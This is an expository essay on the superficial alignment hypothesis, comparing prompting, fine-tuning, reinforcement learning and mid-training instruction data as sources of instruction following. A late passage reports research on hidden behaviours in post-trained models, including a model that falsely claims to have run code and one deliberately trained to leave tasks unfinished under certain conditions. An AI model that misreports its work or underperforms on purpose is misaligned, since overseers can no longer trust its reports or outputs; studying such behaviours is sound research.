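Zhao and colleagues tried to improve a three-example prompt by adding examples from SkillMix, a collection of 4,000 high-quality questions and answers. First-turn scores rose until the prompt held somewhere between 10 and 30 examples, then levelled off. In translation and summarisation, by contrast, large numbers of examples clearly help. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that a model can pick up the style of response from a prompt but gets too weak a signal to learn much else. They also found that URIAL's answers worked almost as well without their questions, which fits this conjecture.

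Choosing examples carefully helped more than adding more of them. The team tried 100 candidates as a fourth example, kept the best, and repeated the search for a fifth and sixth. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.81, closing about two thirds of the gap to the tuned model's 8.27. Because the search selected examples by the MT-Bench scores they produced, some of the gain may be specific to that test.

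The most informative experiment compared prompting and fine-tuning using the same examples. Prompting did well on the first turn. With Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods performed equally well up to 50 examples, after which fine-tuning did better. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 examples to match prompting's best score.

The results were very different for the second turn, which none of the examples included. Fine-tuning on more examples kept improving second-turn answers, in Mistral's case almost to the level of the official tuned model. Putting more examples in the prompt made second-turn answers worse, until they fell below those of the base model with no prompt. Both methods used the same examples, but only fine-tuning generalised beyond the first turn. This result is the paper's strongest evidence for the training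 view.

However, a better prompt also narrows that gap. Adding follow-up questions and answers to the examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, compared with 7.73 for the tuned model. The best result closed more than half the gap, but only after someone had noticed the problem and written a prompt for it.

### Scores that keep rising with more examples

LIMA's 1,000 examples had suggested that a little fine-tuning is enough. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, looked at what happens beyond that point. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on steadily larger sets of examples for one task at a time, and found that the score $P$ after $D$ examples roughly followed a power law:

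$$P = aD^{1/b}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model and task, and a smaller $b$ means faster growth. Multiplying the number of examples by ten multiplies the score by $10^{1/b}$. For Llama-3-8B, the fitted values work out as follows:

| Task and training data | Most examples used | $b$ | Relative gain from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7,500 | 7.66 | 35% |
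| Questions that take several steps (SubQA) | 2,700 | 7.77 | 34% |
| IFEval, trained on Conifer | 5,000 | 11.90 | 21% |
| IFEval, trained on Dolly | 15,000 | 21.12 | 12% |
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 10,000 | 23.43 | 10% |

The two IFEval rows differ because Conifer's requests list requirements, much as IFEval's do, whereas Dolly's are plain questions such as how to start running. With Conifer, the model's IFEval score rises from about 46% after 100 examples to about 64% after 5,000. Raghavendra and colleagues found the instruction-following curves less regular than those for mathematics.

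*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) also supports this view. It compares a full tuning set with smaller subsets that various methods selected for quality. The subsets improved results on tests of knowledge, but the full set consistently did best on IFEval. LIMA's lesson that quality matters more than quantity may not hold for following precise instructions.

The power law counts against the idea that a few examples are enough. Raghavendra and colleagues also dispute the hypothesis's claim that post-training mainly teaches style. To test this, they had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. If later examples taught only style, reasoning errors should have stopped falling too.

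They also fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of GSM8K and the mathematics version 46.5%. But GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time, even though most of them were wrong. This should lower confidence in studies that rely on a model's preferences, including URIAL, whose scores came from GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

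Raghavendra and colleagues' baseline is weak because they tested every model without worked examples in the prompt, so they never compared fine-tuning with a well-prompted base model. Worked examples can make a large difference. In Munjal and colleagues' results, the weakest of five base models, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, solved 56.7% of GSM8K within 20 attempts when the prompt contained only the question, and 73.9% when it also contained worked examples. A prompt could probably have produced some of the improvement that came from the first hundred training examples. Prompting is a less convincing explanation for the improvement between 1,000 and 7,500 examples, because the answer format had stopped changing long before.

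### Rewarding instructions that a program can check

Reinforcement learning has produced the highest scores for following precise instructions. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a harder counterpart to IFEval with 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint. One requires every word's length to be a prime number, and another requires each sentence to begin with the last word of the previous sentence. In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, while many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval.

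Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of constraint. If they are right, this is evidence for the training view, because post-training that only exposed a general ability to follow instructions should have helped about equally with constraints the models had not been trained on. But the new constraints are also harder, which accounts for some of the drop in performance.

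The training method attaches up to six constraints to an ordinary request, has the model write 16 responses, and runs a program to check each constraint. It then judges each response by how its score compares with the average for that prompt. The model trains on IFEval's 25 constraint types and 29 new ones, but none of IFBench's. Its IFEval score therefore measures how well it follows types of constraint it has practised, while its IFBench score measures how far that practice carries over to new types.

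Llama 3.1 8B, trained directly from the base model without instruction tuning, reached 88.2 on IFEval and 54.1 on IFBench. The Qwen2.5-7B base model reached 87.8 and 53.7, while the instruction-tuned version reached only 45.9 on IFBench after this training. However, the runs from base models used a template that calls for reasoning before the answer, so the different starting point may not be the cause of their higher IFBench scores. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) has since reported a much higher IFBench score, 83.13%, after reinforcement learning of the same general kind.

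This training does not always produce an assistant. One prompt posed a word problem about a flower shop's profits and also required nearly a thousand words, six highlighted sections and several keywords, including "shoulder" and "interview". The trained model only repeated the keywords in bold type. The Qwen model trained from base solved only 15.3% of GSM8K. This behaviour looks much more like something the reward reinforced than something pretraining supplied and training merely uncovered. When the team added a score for general quality to the reward, a model that was already post-trained kept most of its quality as a chatbot, but its IFBench score fell from 44.6 to 30.

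### The missing baseline

Pyatkin and colleagues give no scores for the base models before training because, they say, base models lack a chat template. Llama 3.1 8B scored 88.2 after training. With a good prompt, the base model might have scored 30 or 70, so readers can't tell from the paper how much training raised the score.

The stated reason is weak, because the template used to train base models is mostly ordinary text. It describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant thinks it through and then answers. A base model can continue that text before this training, and it must have done so in the first step, because the method trains on the model's own responses. It must also have satisfied some constraints some of the time, because if all 16 responses to a prompt earn the same reward, none scores above the average and the update has nothing to reinforce.

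*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) partly fills this gap for Qwen2.5-7B, reporting that the untrained base model scored 35.7% on IFEval's loose prompt-level accuracy. The two papers report nearly the same score for the tuned version (75.0 and 74.7), so they probably use the same measure. If so, Pyatkin and colleagues' training raised the base model's score by about 52 points. Better prompting might achieve some of that rise without training, since 35.7% is only a floor on what prompts can achieve, but 52 points is a lot to expect from a prompt.

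How far the base model trails its tuned version depends heavily on the test. On InFoBench, where a judging model checks each part of a request separately, the same base model scored 74.8 and its tuned version 78.1. On FollowBench, which adds constraints level by level, the base model satisfied every constraint in 55.9% of cases at the first level and 19.5% at the fifth, compared with 87.4% and 54.4% for the tuned version. The base model could therefore meet most of a request's requirements fairly easily but had more trouble meeting all of them.

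*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, also describes reinforcement learning run directly on a base model, one that had been through mid-training. Precise instruction following was among the tasks. Before the reinforcement learning, the developers tested prompts on the model and chose a simple one for each kind of task. These prompts greatly outperformed the standard templates used with post-trained models, which contain special markers that hardly occur in Olmo 3's earlier training data. The developers also cite earlier work in which fixing the template improved results more than reinforcement learning did. A paper that lacks a prompted baseline can easily credit training with an improvement that came from the template.

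### Whether the ability was absent before

Defenders of the pretraining view respond to all of these results by arguing that a gain from training does not show that the ability was absent before. For example, a base model might satisfy an instruction in 5% of its responses, and training might raise that to 90%. The base model already followed the instruction sometimes, and with 64 attempts it would have had a 96% chance of at least one success.

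*VerIF* (2025) found something like this on IFEval. Two models did over 20% better when they had 64 attempts and any could count than when they had one, and the paper treats the difference as potential for reinforcement learning to exploit. Both models were already instruction-tuned, so the result shows that later training may only raise the odds of responses a tuned model already gives, but it doesn't show the same for a base model. The reply also applies to Raghavendra and colleagues' curves, since a model can reason correctly more often without having learnt a new way of reasoning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* objects that critics have exploited the hypothesis's undefined terms.

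The reply is fair, but it is meaningful only with a limit on the number of attempts. *Olmo 3* tests this on competition mathematics. Reinforcement learning from the base model raised both the share of problems solved on a single attempt and the share solved at least once in 32 attempts. The developers conclude that training took the model beyond its initial capabilities. Rewards given at random did not improve scores on their benchmarks, so practice in the format alone does not explain the gain.

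## The view that training makes an existing ability cheap to reach

The intermediate position is that a base model already has much of an assistant's ability, and that post-training reduces the number of attempts needed to elicit it. For example, a behaviour that a base model produces once in 64 attempts might appear every time after post-training. Part of the evidence comes from experiments in which very little training, or the wrong kind of training, produced a model that follows instructions. The rest comes from attempts to measure how much information a base model still needs.

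### Answers without questions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, deleted every instruction from LIMA's training set and fine-tuned base models on the 1,030 responses alone. They call this response tuning. Ordinary instruction tuning raises $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a response $y$ given its instruction $x$, while response tuning raises only $p(y)$. The model learns what responses look like, but nothing in the data links a response to its instruction.

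They then gave the models ordinary requests from AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model picks the better of two responses, with a correction for length. Each model was compared with the same base model after normal tuning on LIMA's full pairs, so 50% would mean equal quality. Untuned Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of the time and the response-tuned version 43.3%, while the figures for OLMo-7B were 4.7% and 43.7%. Every model wrote its most probable token at each step, so the answers didn't depend on random sampling. Hewitt had expected response tuning to produce a nonsense model, according to a blog post with the same title as the paper.

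The team checked two possible shortcuts. Some LIMA responses begin by restating the question, which would show the model an instruction paired with its response. The team used GPT-4 to find and rewrite 99 such responses, and response-tuned OLMo still won 43.3% of the time. The template's labels, "user" and "assistant", might also have hinted at the desired behavior. When the team replaced them with "A" and "B", response-tuned Llama won 41.8% of the time.

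So the pairing of questions with answers must come from pretraining, and Hewitt and colleagues tested for it. They measured how often a model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction. Guessing would score 50%. The Llama base model scored 80.4% and its instruction-tuned version 77.4%, while the two OLMo versions scored 74.5% and 74.3%. They suggest that a base model already ranks the right answer above a wrong one, but ranks text that isn't an answer above both. Making all answer-like text more probable would then be enough to make the right answer rank first.

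This explanation is neat, but the ranking test is easy. A response to another, randomly chosen instruction is usually about a different subject, so a model could do well just by matching topics. The test doesn't show whether a base model would rank a 300-word summary above a 280-word one when the request asks for at least 300 words.

### One narrow task

Response tuning still showed the models what good answers look like. In the next experiment, Hewitt and colleagues took that away too, by fine-tuning each model on a single narrow task whose outputs would be wrong for most requests. The same contest against normally tuned models gave these win rates:

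| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Models trained only on poems write recognisable biographies or recipes on request, rather than answering everything in verse. The model trained on mathematics used that dataset's notation for questions that closely resembled school problems. It answered most other requests in ordinary prose, but still ended with four hash signs and a number, as every solution in its training data did.

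Chess is the exception. Nearly all the chess-trained models' outputs were chess games, so not all fine-tuning produces instruction following. Hewitt and colleagues suspect the cause is that chess games open in so few ways. Another difference is that the chess inputs were pairs of player ratings, whereas the other four datasets contained something like a request.

A win rate of 23% is also not very good. The judge preferred the opponent, a 7-billion-parameter model with a thousand training examples, about three times in four. The untuned models received only the request inside a template, with no worked examples, so Llama's score of 2.4% reflects its default behavior. Llama would surely have scored higher with URIAL's prompt.

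### Three rules and no training

Lin and colleagues had found that a tuned model and its base model mostly choose the same tokens. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the difference simple. A weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, and working out which of the other 5% to change, and how, could still be very hard. To show that the change can be simple, they wrote one by hand. At each step they multiplied the base model's probability for each possible next token $w$ by a probability from a short set of rules:

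$$p_{\text{new}}(w) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{base}}(w)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w)$$

Dividing by $Z$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rules give each token a score, and a score of $s$ multiplies the token's odds against an unscored token by $e^s$. There are three of them:

1. The token that ends the response starts with a score of 0, which rises steadily to 15 by the 250th token. Halfway there, the model is already about 1,800 times as likely to stop, relative to other choices, as it would otherwise be.
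2. Fifteen tokens get a fixed score throughout. The rule lowers the odds of "I", "We", "What", "should" and the symbols that make up the template's markers, and raises those of line breaks, exclamation marks and the symbols for lists and headings.
3. Any token already used in the response loses 1.5, which cuts its odds to about 22% of what they were.

With these rules and no change to its weights, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of the time, about the same as after training on a thousand mathematics problems. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the first rule, 16.3% without the second and 14.3% without the third. The rules correspond to faults in the base model, which tends to run on too long, repeat the template, and write a reasonable first sentence followed by variations on it.

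None of the rules depends on the content of the request, so the base model must have made the answers relevant. This strongly supports the first half of the intermediate position. However, the rules contain some human knowledge, because Hewitt and colleagues adjusted them by hand on 56 practice requests. The answers also aren't impressive, and Hewitt and colleagues consider only one of the samples printed in the paper really good. In a blog post, Hewitt calls the rules a "constructive proof" that a simple change can produce instruction following, and adds that fine-tuning on a single task probably does something else.

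Meta may have included instruction data in Llama 2's pretraining data, which would make the results of all three experiments less surprising. The team therefore repeated the training experiments on OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included any.

### Task complexity

These experiments show that a small change is enough for basic instruction following, but the changes are hard to compare in size, since one is a thousand poems and another is twenty lines of code. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts such changes on a single scale by treating each one as a computer program and measuring its length in bits.

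They define a task $T$ by its possible inputs, how likely each input is, and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score is its average over those inputs. The complexity of the task at score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\,\}$$

A program that gets 90% of school mathematics problems right would presumably be very long, since it has to cope with English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. It could be much shorter if it were free to use a trained model. With $\theta$ for the model's weights and $P_\theta$ for a program with access to them, the conditional complexity is

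$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

The difference $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the information the model contains about the task. The definition adapts Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string exactly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the single string with a range of inputs and require a target score instead of exact output. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many tasks have high complexity on their own but low complexity given a pretrained model.

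To apply this, they write each way of adapting a model as a Python script plus any data the script needs. They don't count standard software libraries or the model's weights.

A prompt becomes a script that contains the prompt's text in compressed form. The script unpacks the text, puts it in front of each test question and runs the model. The compression uses the model's predictions, so a token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. A prompt made up mostly of tokens to which the model assigns high probability therefore takes very few bits.

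A training set can be written as a script that decompresses a batch of examples, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to decompress the next batch. Later examples take fewer bits to store if the model has learnt to predict them. After training, the script runs the model on the test questions.

The program directly includes the adapter, the small set of added weights that LoRA trains. For a weight matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, a LoRA adapter of rank $r$ adds $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ numbers at 16 bits each. With 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and a rank of one, the adapter adds 8,192 numbers, or about 131,000 bits, and a model has many such matrices. Another version of the method also learns how few numbers, and how few bits per number, are enough.

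No general procedure can find the shortest program for a task. What the researchers can do is find a program that works and measure it, which shows that the complexity is at most that much:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \le \mathrm{len}(P)$$

A shorter program may always exist, and the estimate can vary greatly with the method. Earlier work had compressed the effect of fine-tuning to about one bit per weight, which comes to 3 billion bits for the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. But a program can also repeat the fine-tuning from the training data, and the largest of the three training sets takes up only about 30 million bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried to shorten their programs by combining training examples with a few adjustable weights. It didn't help, and they don't know whether this means their estimates are close to the shortest possible length.

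### What the prices turned out to be

The team tried these methods on SmolLM3 and on the Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. For each model and task, they kept only the programs that no other program beat on both length and score, giving a curve of the best score found at each length.

On school mathematics, accuracy rises even with short programs. With an empty prompt, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. Most of the shortest programs were prompts, and the script for a prompt takes up 3,704 bits. If this program was a prompt too, its compressed text took up about 650 bits, or 82 bytes, which is close to what the first position predicts.

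Precise instruction following was much more expensive. On IFEval, the best score they could get from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was:

- 26.6% starting from random weights;
- 68.5% starting from the pretrained weights, with a program of about $2.5 \times 10^7$ bits, or 3 megabytes.

A model with no pretraining can satisfy about a quarter of IFEval's checks, because they test only form. Pretraining made the other 42 points possible, but did not make them reachable with a prompt alone. Even at ten bits per token, $2.5 \times 10^7$ bits is 2.5 million tokens, far more than these models can take in at once. With a program of 100,000 bits, the score was still well below its maximum.

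The shortest programs on the curve are prompts, which bring modest gains. Fine-tuning on part of the training set does best at middle lengths, and the longest programs are adapters. However, the team put less work into prompts than into training. They tried one hand-written explanation with two examples, and otherwise varied only the number of examples, up to what a single GPU could hold. Zhao and colleagues got much better results from prompts by searching for the right examples, so a better short program for IFEval may well exist.

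After post-training, the curve is nearly flat because the model already does well with a minimal prompt. Programs longer than about $10^4$ bits, little more than a kilobyte, hardly improve the score. The program length needed therefore falls 2,500-fold, from $2.5 \times 10^7$ bits to $10^4$. This is the best quantitative evidence for the intermediate position, although both figures are upper bounds, so the true ratio could be larger or smaller.

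Vergara-Browne and colleagues raise the objection that Olmo 3's ability on IFEval may have become easier to reach because its developers trained it for IFEval. The post-training data for both Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 included exercises modelled on IFEval and GSM8K. To address this, they repeated the comparison on English-to-French translation and on e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They present these results only as graphs, without discussing them, and every figure they quote for how much easier the abilities became to reach comes from the two tasks that the post-training data covered.

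The comparison may also attribute effects of mid-training to post-training. In most of the experiments, "pretrained" means the end of the first training stage, before mid-training. Between that point and post-training, Olmo 3 trained on another 150 billion tokens and SmolLM3 on another 3.2 trillion. Olmo 3's post-training used 45 billion.

The score of 68.5% "from the pretrained checkpoint" also depended on examples from a model that had already learnt these constraints through reinforcement learning. IFEval has no training set, so the team took 15,000 suitable prompts and had a post-trained 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 write ten answers to each. Discarding wrong answers and duplicates left 37,000 examples. By design, task complexity counts only the length of the finished program and leaves out the work of finding it, including producing these examples. A short prompt therefore has low complexity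 even if it takes a year to discover.

One result fits the intermediate position poorly. On GSM8K, the score of pretrained SmolLM3 kept rising until the program reached about $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits. SmolLM3 has 3 billion weights, so a complete copy at 16 bits per weight takes up $4.8 \times 10^{10}$ bits. A program of that size has room for a whole new model and need not use the pretrained one. The estimate therefore gives no evidence that pretraining reduced the number of bits needed to reach SmolLM3's top score of 58.4%.

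### Superficial knowledge in the output layer

An earlier attempt to make the hypothesis precise asked where in the network a change has to happen. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, count knowledge as superficial if it only restyles the choice of tokens and leaves the model's processing of the text alone. A language model first turns the text so far, $x_t$, into a list of internal numbers $f(x_t)$. Its last layer, a matrix $W$, converts these into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

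$$l_t = W f(x_t)$$

Chen and colleagues froze everything before the last layer of the Llama-2 base models. They added an adjustment $\Delta W$ to the last layer and trained it to reproduce the chat model's predictions as closely as possible. They counted whatever the adjusted base model could do as superficial and called the rest deeper knowledge.

Adjusting only the last layer was enough to match the chat model on safety. The 7-billion-parameter base model gave harmful answers to 66% of a set of dangerous requests, while the adjusted and chat models gave none. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers to misleading questions, the base model scored 34%, the adjusted model 66% and the chat model 68%. On GSM8K, the three scores were 3.7%, 14.0% and 23.0%. Averaged over two model sizes, adjusting the last layer recovered 78% of the chat model's gain over the base model on TruthfulQA and 58% on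 GSM8K. In both sizes, the adjusted model did better than URIAL's prompt on all three tests, though it had trained on questions from the same datasets.

In one of the problems, someone buys three dozen doughnuts at \$68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at \$80 and six dozen cheesecakes at \$55. The base model added the three prices and answered \$203. The adjusted model opened with "To find the total cost" and correctly worked out \$204, \$160 and \$330, but added them up to \$894. The chat model got the right total, \$694. On average, the adjusted model's predictions were almost identical to the chat model's for about the first ten tokens and diverged later. Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training adds some reasoning ability as well as style.

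Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit "superficial" to what a single layer can express. When they trained only the last layer of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate. A last layer is large because it has a row of weights for every token. With 100,000 tokens and 4,000 weights per row, it would take up $6.4 \times 10^9$ bits, more than a thousand times the $5 \times 10^6$ bits with which the same model reached its best score on GSM8K.

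The objection is sound, and prompts further support it. A prompt doesn't change the weights, but it changes the internal numbers $f(x_t)$, since these depend on all the text so far. A good prompt can therefore make a base model process a problem differently, which no adjustment to the last layer can do. The 42% of the GSM8K gain that Chen and colleagues couldn't recover may include new ability, but it may also include ability that the base model already had in its earlier layers. The objection matters less for their safety result. A variant of the adjustment learnt from the 7-billion-parameter chat model also stopped the 13-billion-parameter base model from giving harmful answers, as one would expect if refusing mostly means choosing different opening words.

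### A resolution or a new name

The original hypothesis made at least one definite prediction, that a small set of examples would be enough. The essay *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* calls the hypothesis vaguely worded but argues that this prediction is false. The power law that Raghavendra and colleagues found is also evidence against the prediction. The definition of task complexity, however, includes the target score. A high enough score on any task may require a lot of information, so under this definition a score that keeps rising with more data no longer contradicts the hypothesis.

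Vergara-Browne and colleagues also decline to say how short a program must be to count as superficial, because they see no principled place to draw the line. This gives the charge of renaming some force, since the two camps could accept every number in the paper and still disagree. The first camp would say that three megabytes is tiny next to the 24 terabytes of text in Olmo 3's pretraining. But three megabytes is also a large body of correct worked answers, and the second camp would say that supplying those is what people mean by training.

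The paper also cannot measure how much information pretraining supplied, because that would require knowing the complexity of the task without any model. That complexity does have an upper bound. A program containing the entire adapted 7-billion-parameter model would be about $1.1 \times 10^{11}$ bits long and would score the same 68.5% on IFEval. Access to the pretrained weights therefore shortens the best known program by a factor of about 4,500. Nobody knows how much of that reduction would remain if someone found the shortest program that works without them.

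Even so, a price is more useful than the word "superficial", because researchers can refine it and check it against other evidence. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, refine it. They start from the observation that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical in a test without examples, and that fine-tuning can improve the score in both cases. Their measure adds up the cost in bits of each training answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$, just before the model trains on it, and subtracts what the same number of new answers would cost the finished model:

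$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n \, L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell$ is the code length of one answer in bits, $\theta_{i-1}$ the weights before training on that answer, $\theta^*$ the final weights and $L_{\text{test}}$ the average code length of a new answer. Suppose four training answers take 9, 4, 2 and 1 bits, and a new answer takes 1 bit under the finished model. The total is 16 bits, but four answers would still take 4 bits under the finished model, so the model has absorbed 12. The subtraction matters because answers can be long and unpredictable without teaching the model anything. Random labels take many bits to store, but a model absorbs almost nothing from them that helps with new questions.

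On this account, a model should need to absorb little information to use an ability it already has, and more to learn a new one. Donoway and colleagues also show in simplified models that learning a format causes a brief early change in the loss, separate from the slower effect of acquiring an ability. The difference between eliciting and teaching is still a matter of degree, and the measure doesn't set a number of bits that divides them.

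*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether unwanted behaviours already known to be present in post-trained models are easier to train. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of a behaviour while updating only a random fraction of the trainable weights, then divided the resulting score by the score from updating all of them. An earlier large search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When 5% of the weights were updated, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. The difference appeared only at intermediate fractions, because the model learnt none of the behaviours with far fewer weights and all three when every weight was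 updated.

Here the evidence that the behaviour was already present came from prompts, and training separately showed that changing a small share of the weights was enough to bring it out, so the view made a prediction that could have failed. It is less clear what the share of weights needed measures. In a similar test, Google's Gemma 3 learnt to express distress, which it was known to do in long conversations, by changing only 5% of its weights. It needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in modern Greek, or to mention birds in almost every sentence. Gemma can presumably do both if asked, so the share needed seems to depend on how readily a model already shows a behaviour in some setting, not on whether it is able to. Needing a large share doesn't prove that a behaviour is absent either. Kane and colleagues had trained one model to leave tasks unfinished under certain conditions,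 and it struggled to learn this more generally from a small share of its weights, as did models without the habit. If the same holds for base models, instruction tuning that needs few weights would be a sign that they already answer requests in some of the text they produce, but tuning that needs many would leave the question open.

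## Are base models already trained on instructions?

The prompts, hand-written rules and light fine-tuning in the earlier experiments are meant to reveal what a model learnt from predicting ordinary text, which they can do only if the model was trained on ordinary text alone. If a base model has already trained on conversations with assistants, or on instructions paired with responses, a prompt that makes it act like an assistant may just be eliciting what it learnt from those examples. The view that pretraining supplies the ability to follow instructions would then lose much of its evidence, because developers would have moved part of instruction tuning to an earlier stage.

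### How instructions get into a base model

Some assistant replies enter pretraining data by accident. People have been posting ChatGPT's answers online since OpenAI released it in November 2022, and crawlers that collect web pages for pretraining pick them up. A model can therefore learn what an assistant's reply looks like without anyone intending it. Questions and answers written by people, such as those on Stack Exchange, differ from these replies because they are part of the ordinary text that, on the pretraining view, the ability comes from.

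Developers can also add instruction data to a base model's training deliberately, and *Olmo 3* reports exact amounts. Its developers mid-trained the base model on a mix of 100 billion tokens, of which 6.1 billion were instruction data. About 5 billion came from FLAN, the collection of academic tasks that Ouyang and colleagues had tried on GPT-3. The other 1.1 billion came from Tülu 3, a dataset made for instruction-tuning an earlier family of assistants. The Tülu portion alone contains 1.45 million documents, over a thousand times the number of examples in LIMA's training set. About another 8% of the mix was step-by-step reasoning, mostly written by other models.

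The developers added both kinds of data to prepare the model for post-training, including the reinforcement learning they ran directly on the base model. The simple prompts that worked so well in that experiment were therefore given to a model already trained to answer instructions.

Other developers do the same. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Japanese models that were mid-trained on 1.26 trillion tokens. Half of the mix came from a new corpus built around instructions and responses, with the stated aim of improving instruction following. The corpus also contains plain code, so instructions make up less than half of the mix. Instella-MoE's developers reused Olmo 3's mid-training mix, including its instruction data (*Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026). Tu and colleagues report that when instructions make up about 1% of the training samples, a model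 needs much less instruction tuning later.

Most base models seem to have been trained on some instruction data. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, the announcement of a 400-billion-parameter model, "most 'base' releases have some instruction data baked in". The company therefore also released TrueBase, a checkpoint from after 10 trillion tokens of pretraining, before any instruction data. Even TrueBase was probably trained on a lot of AI-generated text. The full training run used 17 trillion tokens from a dataset curated by another company, DatologyAI, which includes over 8 trillion synthetic tokens made with a range of rephrasing methods. Only 7 trillion tokens of training came after TrueBase, so if the run used all the synthetic text, at least a trillion tokens of it came before. Tu and colleagues describe rephrasing methods that turn web pages into questions and answers, instructions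 or dialogue, which makes web text harder to distinguish from instruction data.

A base model's output sometimes shows that it was trained on instructions. In short trials, the Olmo 3 developers formatted the Tülu data with the special markers of a chat template. The resulting base models wrote the markers into their answers, which disrupted the program that extracts the final answer and reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 49.4% to zero. With the template written in ordinary text, accuracy was 46.0%. The developers' final mix separates messages with blank lines instead. A base model that writes chat markers unprompted has very likely been trained on them, but one that doesn't may still have been trained on millions of instructions, as Olmo 3 was.

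### What a small share of instruction data changes

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, measured the effect directly. They continued training a partly trained model with 1.9 billion parameters in two separate runs of 50,000 steps each. One run used only natural text, while the other used 7% instruction data. The runs were otherwise identical.

| Test | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data |
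|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 43.8% | 51.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 42.8% | 59.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.8% | 28.9% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 12.2% | 18.3% |
| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation of a scene) | 63.2% | 57.8% |

The team considers a gain of about 7 points on MMLU large enough to reorder public leaderboards. The gain also affects how to interpret comparisons between base models and assistants. For example, Munjal and colleagues found large base models competitive with their tuned versions at calculation, which instruction data in the base models' training may partly explain.

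It isn't clear how much of the gain is new ability. Instruction data often consists of exam questions with answers, so the model may have learned the format of the tests or even seen the tests themselves. When the Olmo 3 developers searched their mid-training data for benchmark questions, they found entire test or validation sets, and FLAN was among the worst sources. The evidence from HellaSwag is mixed. The drop fits the idea that the model was adapting to exams at the expense of ordinary text, but Bilibili also released two fully trained models, and the one trained with instruction data scored 80.7% on HellaSwag, compared with 62.6% for the one trained without it.

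*Olmo 3* reports a similar comparison with a smaller effect. Adding instruction data and written-out reasoning to the mid-training mix, while keeping the total number of tokens constant, raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7. Mathematics scores rose the most, from 43.1 to 48.7. The developers added both kinds of data together, so the result doesn't show how much the instruction data contributed on its own.

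In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied how instruction data affects later reinforcement learning. They had noticed that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model improved steadily when rewarded for correct mathematics, whereas a Llama base model of the same size barely improved. Llama tended to start with a boxed final answer and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit. Before applying reinforcement learning, the team mid-trained the Llama model on 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and worked problems, with or without a 1% share of instruction data.

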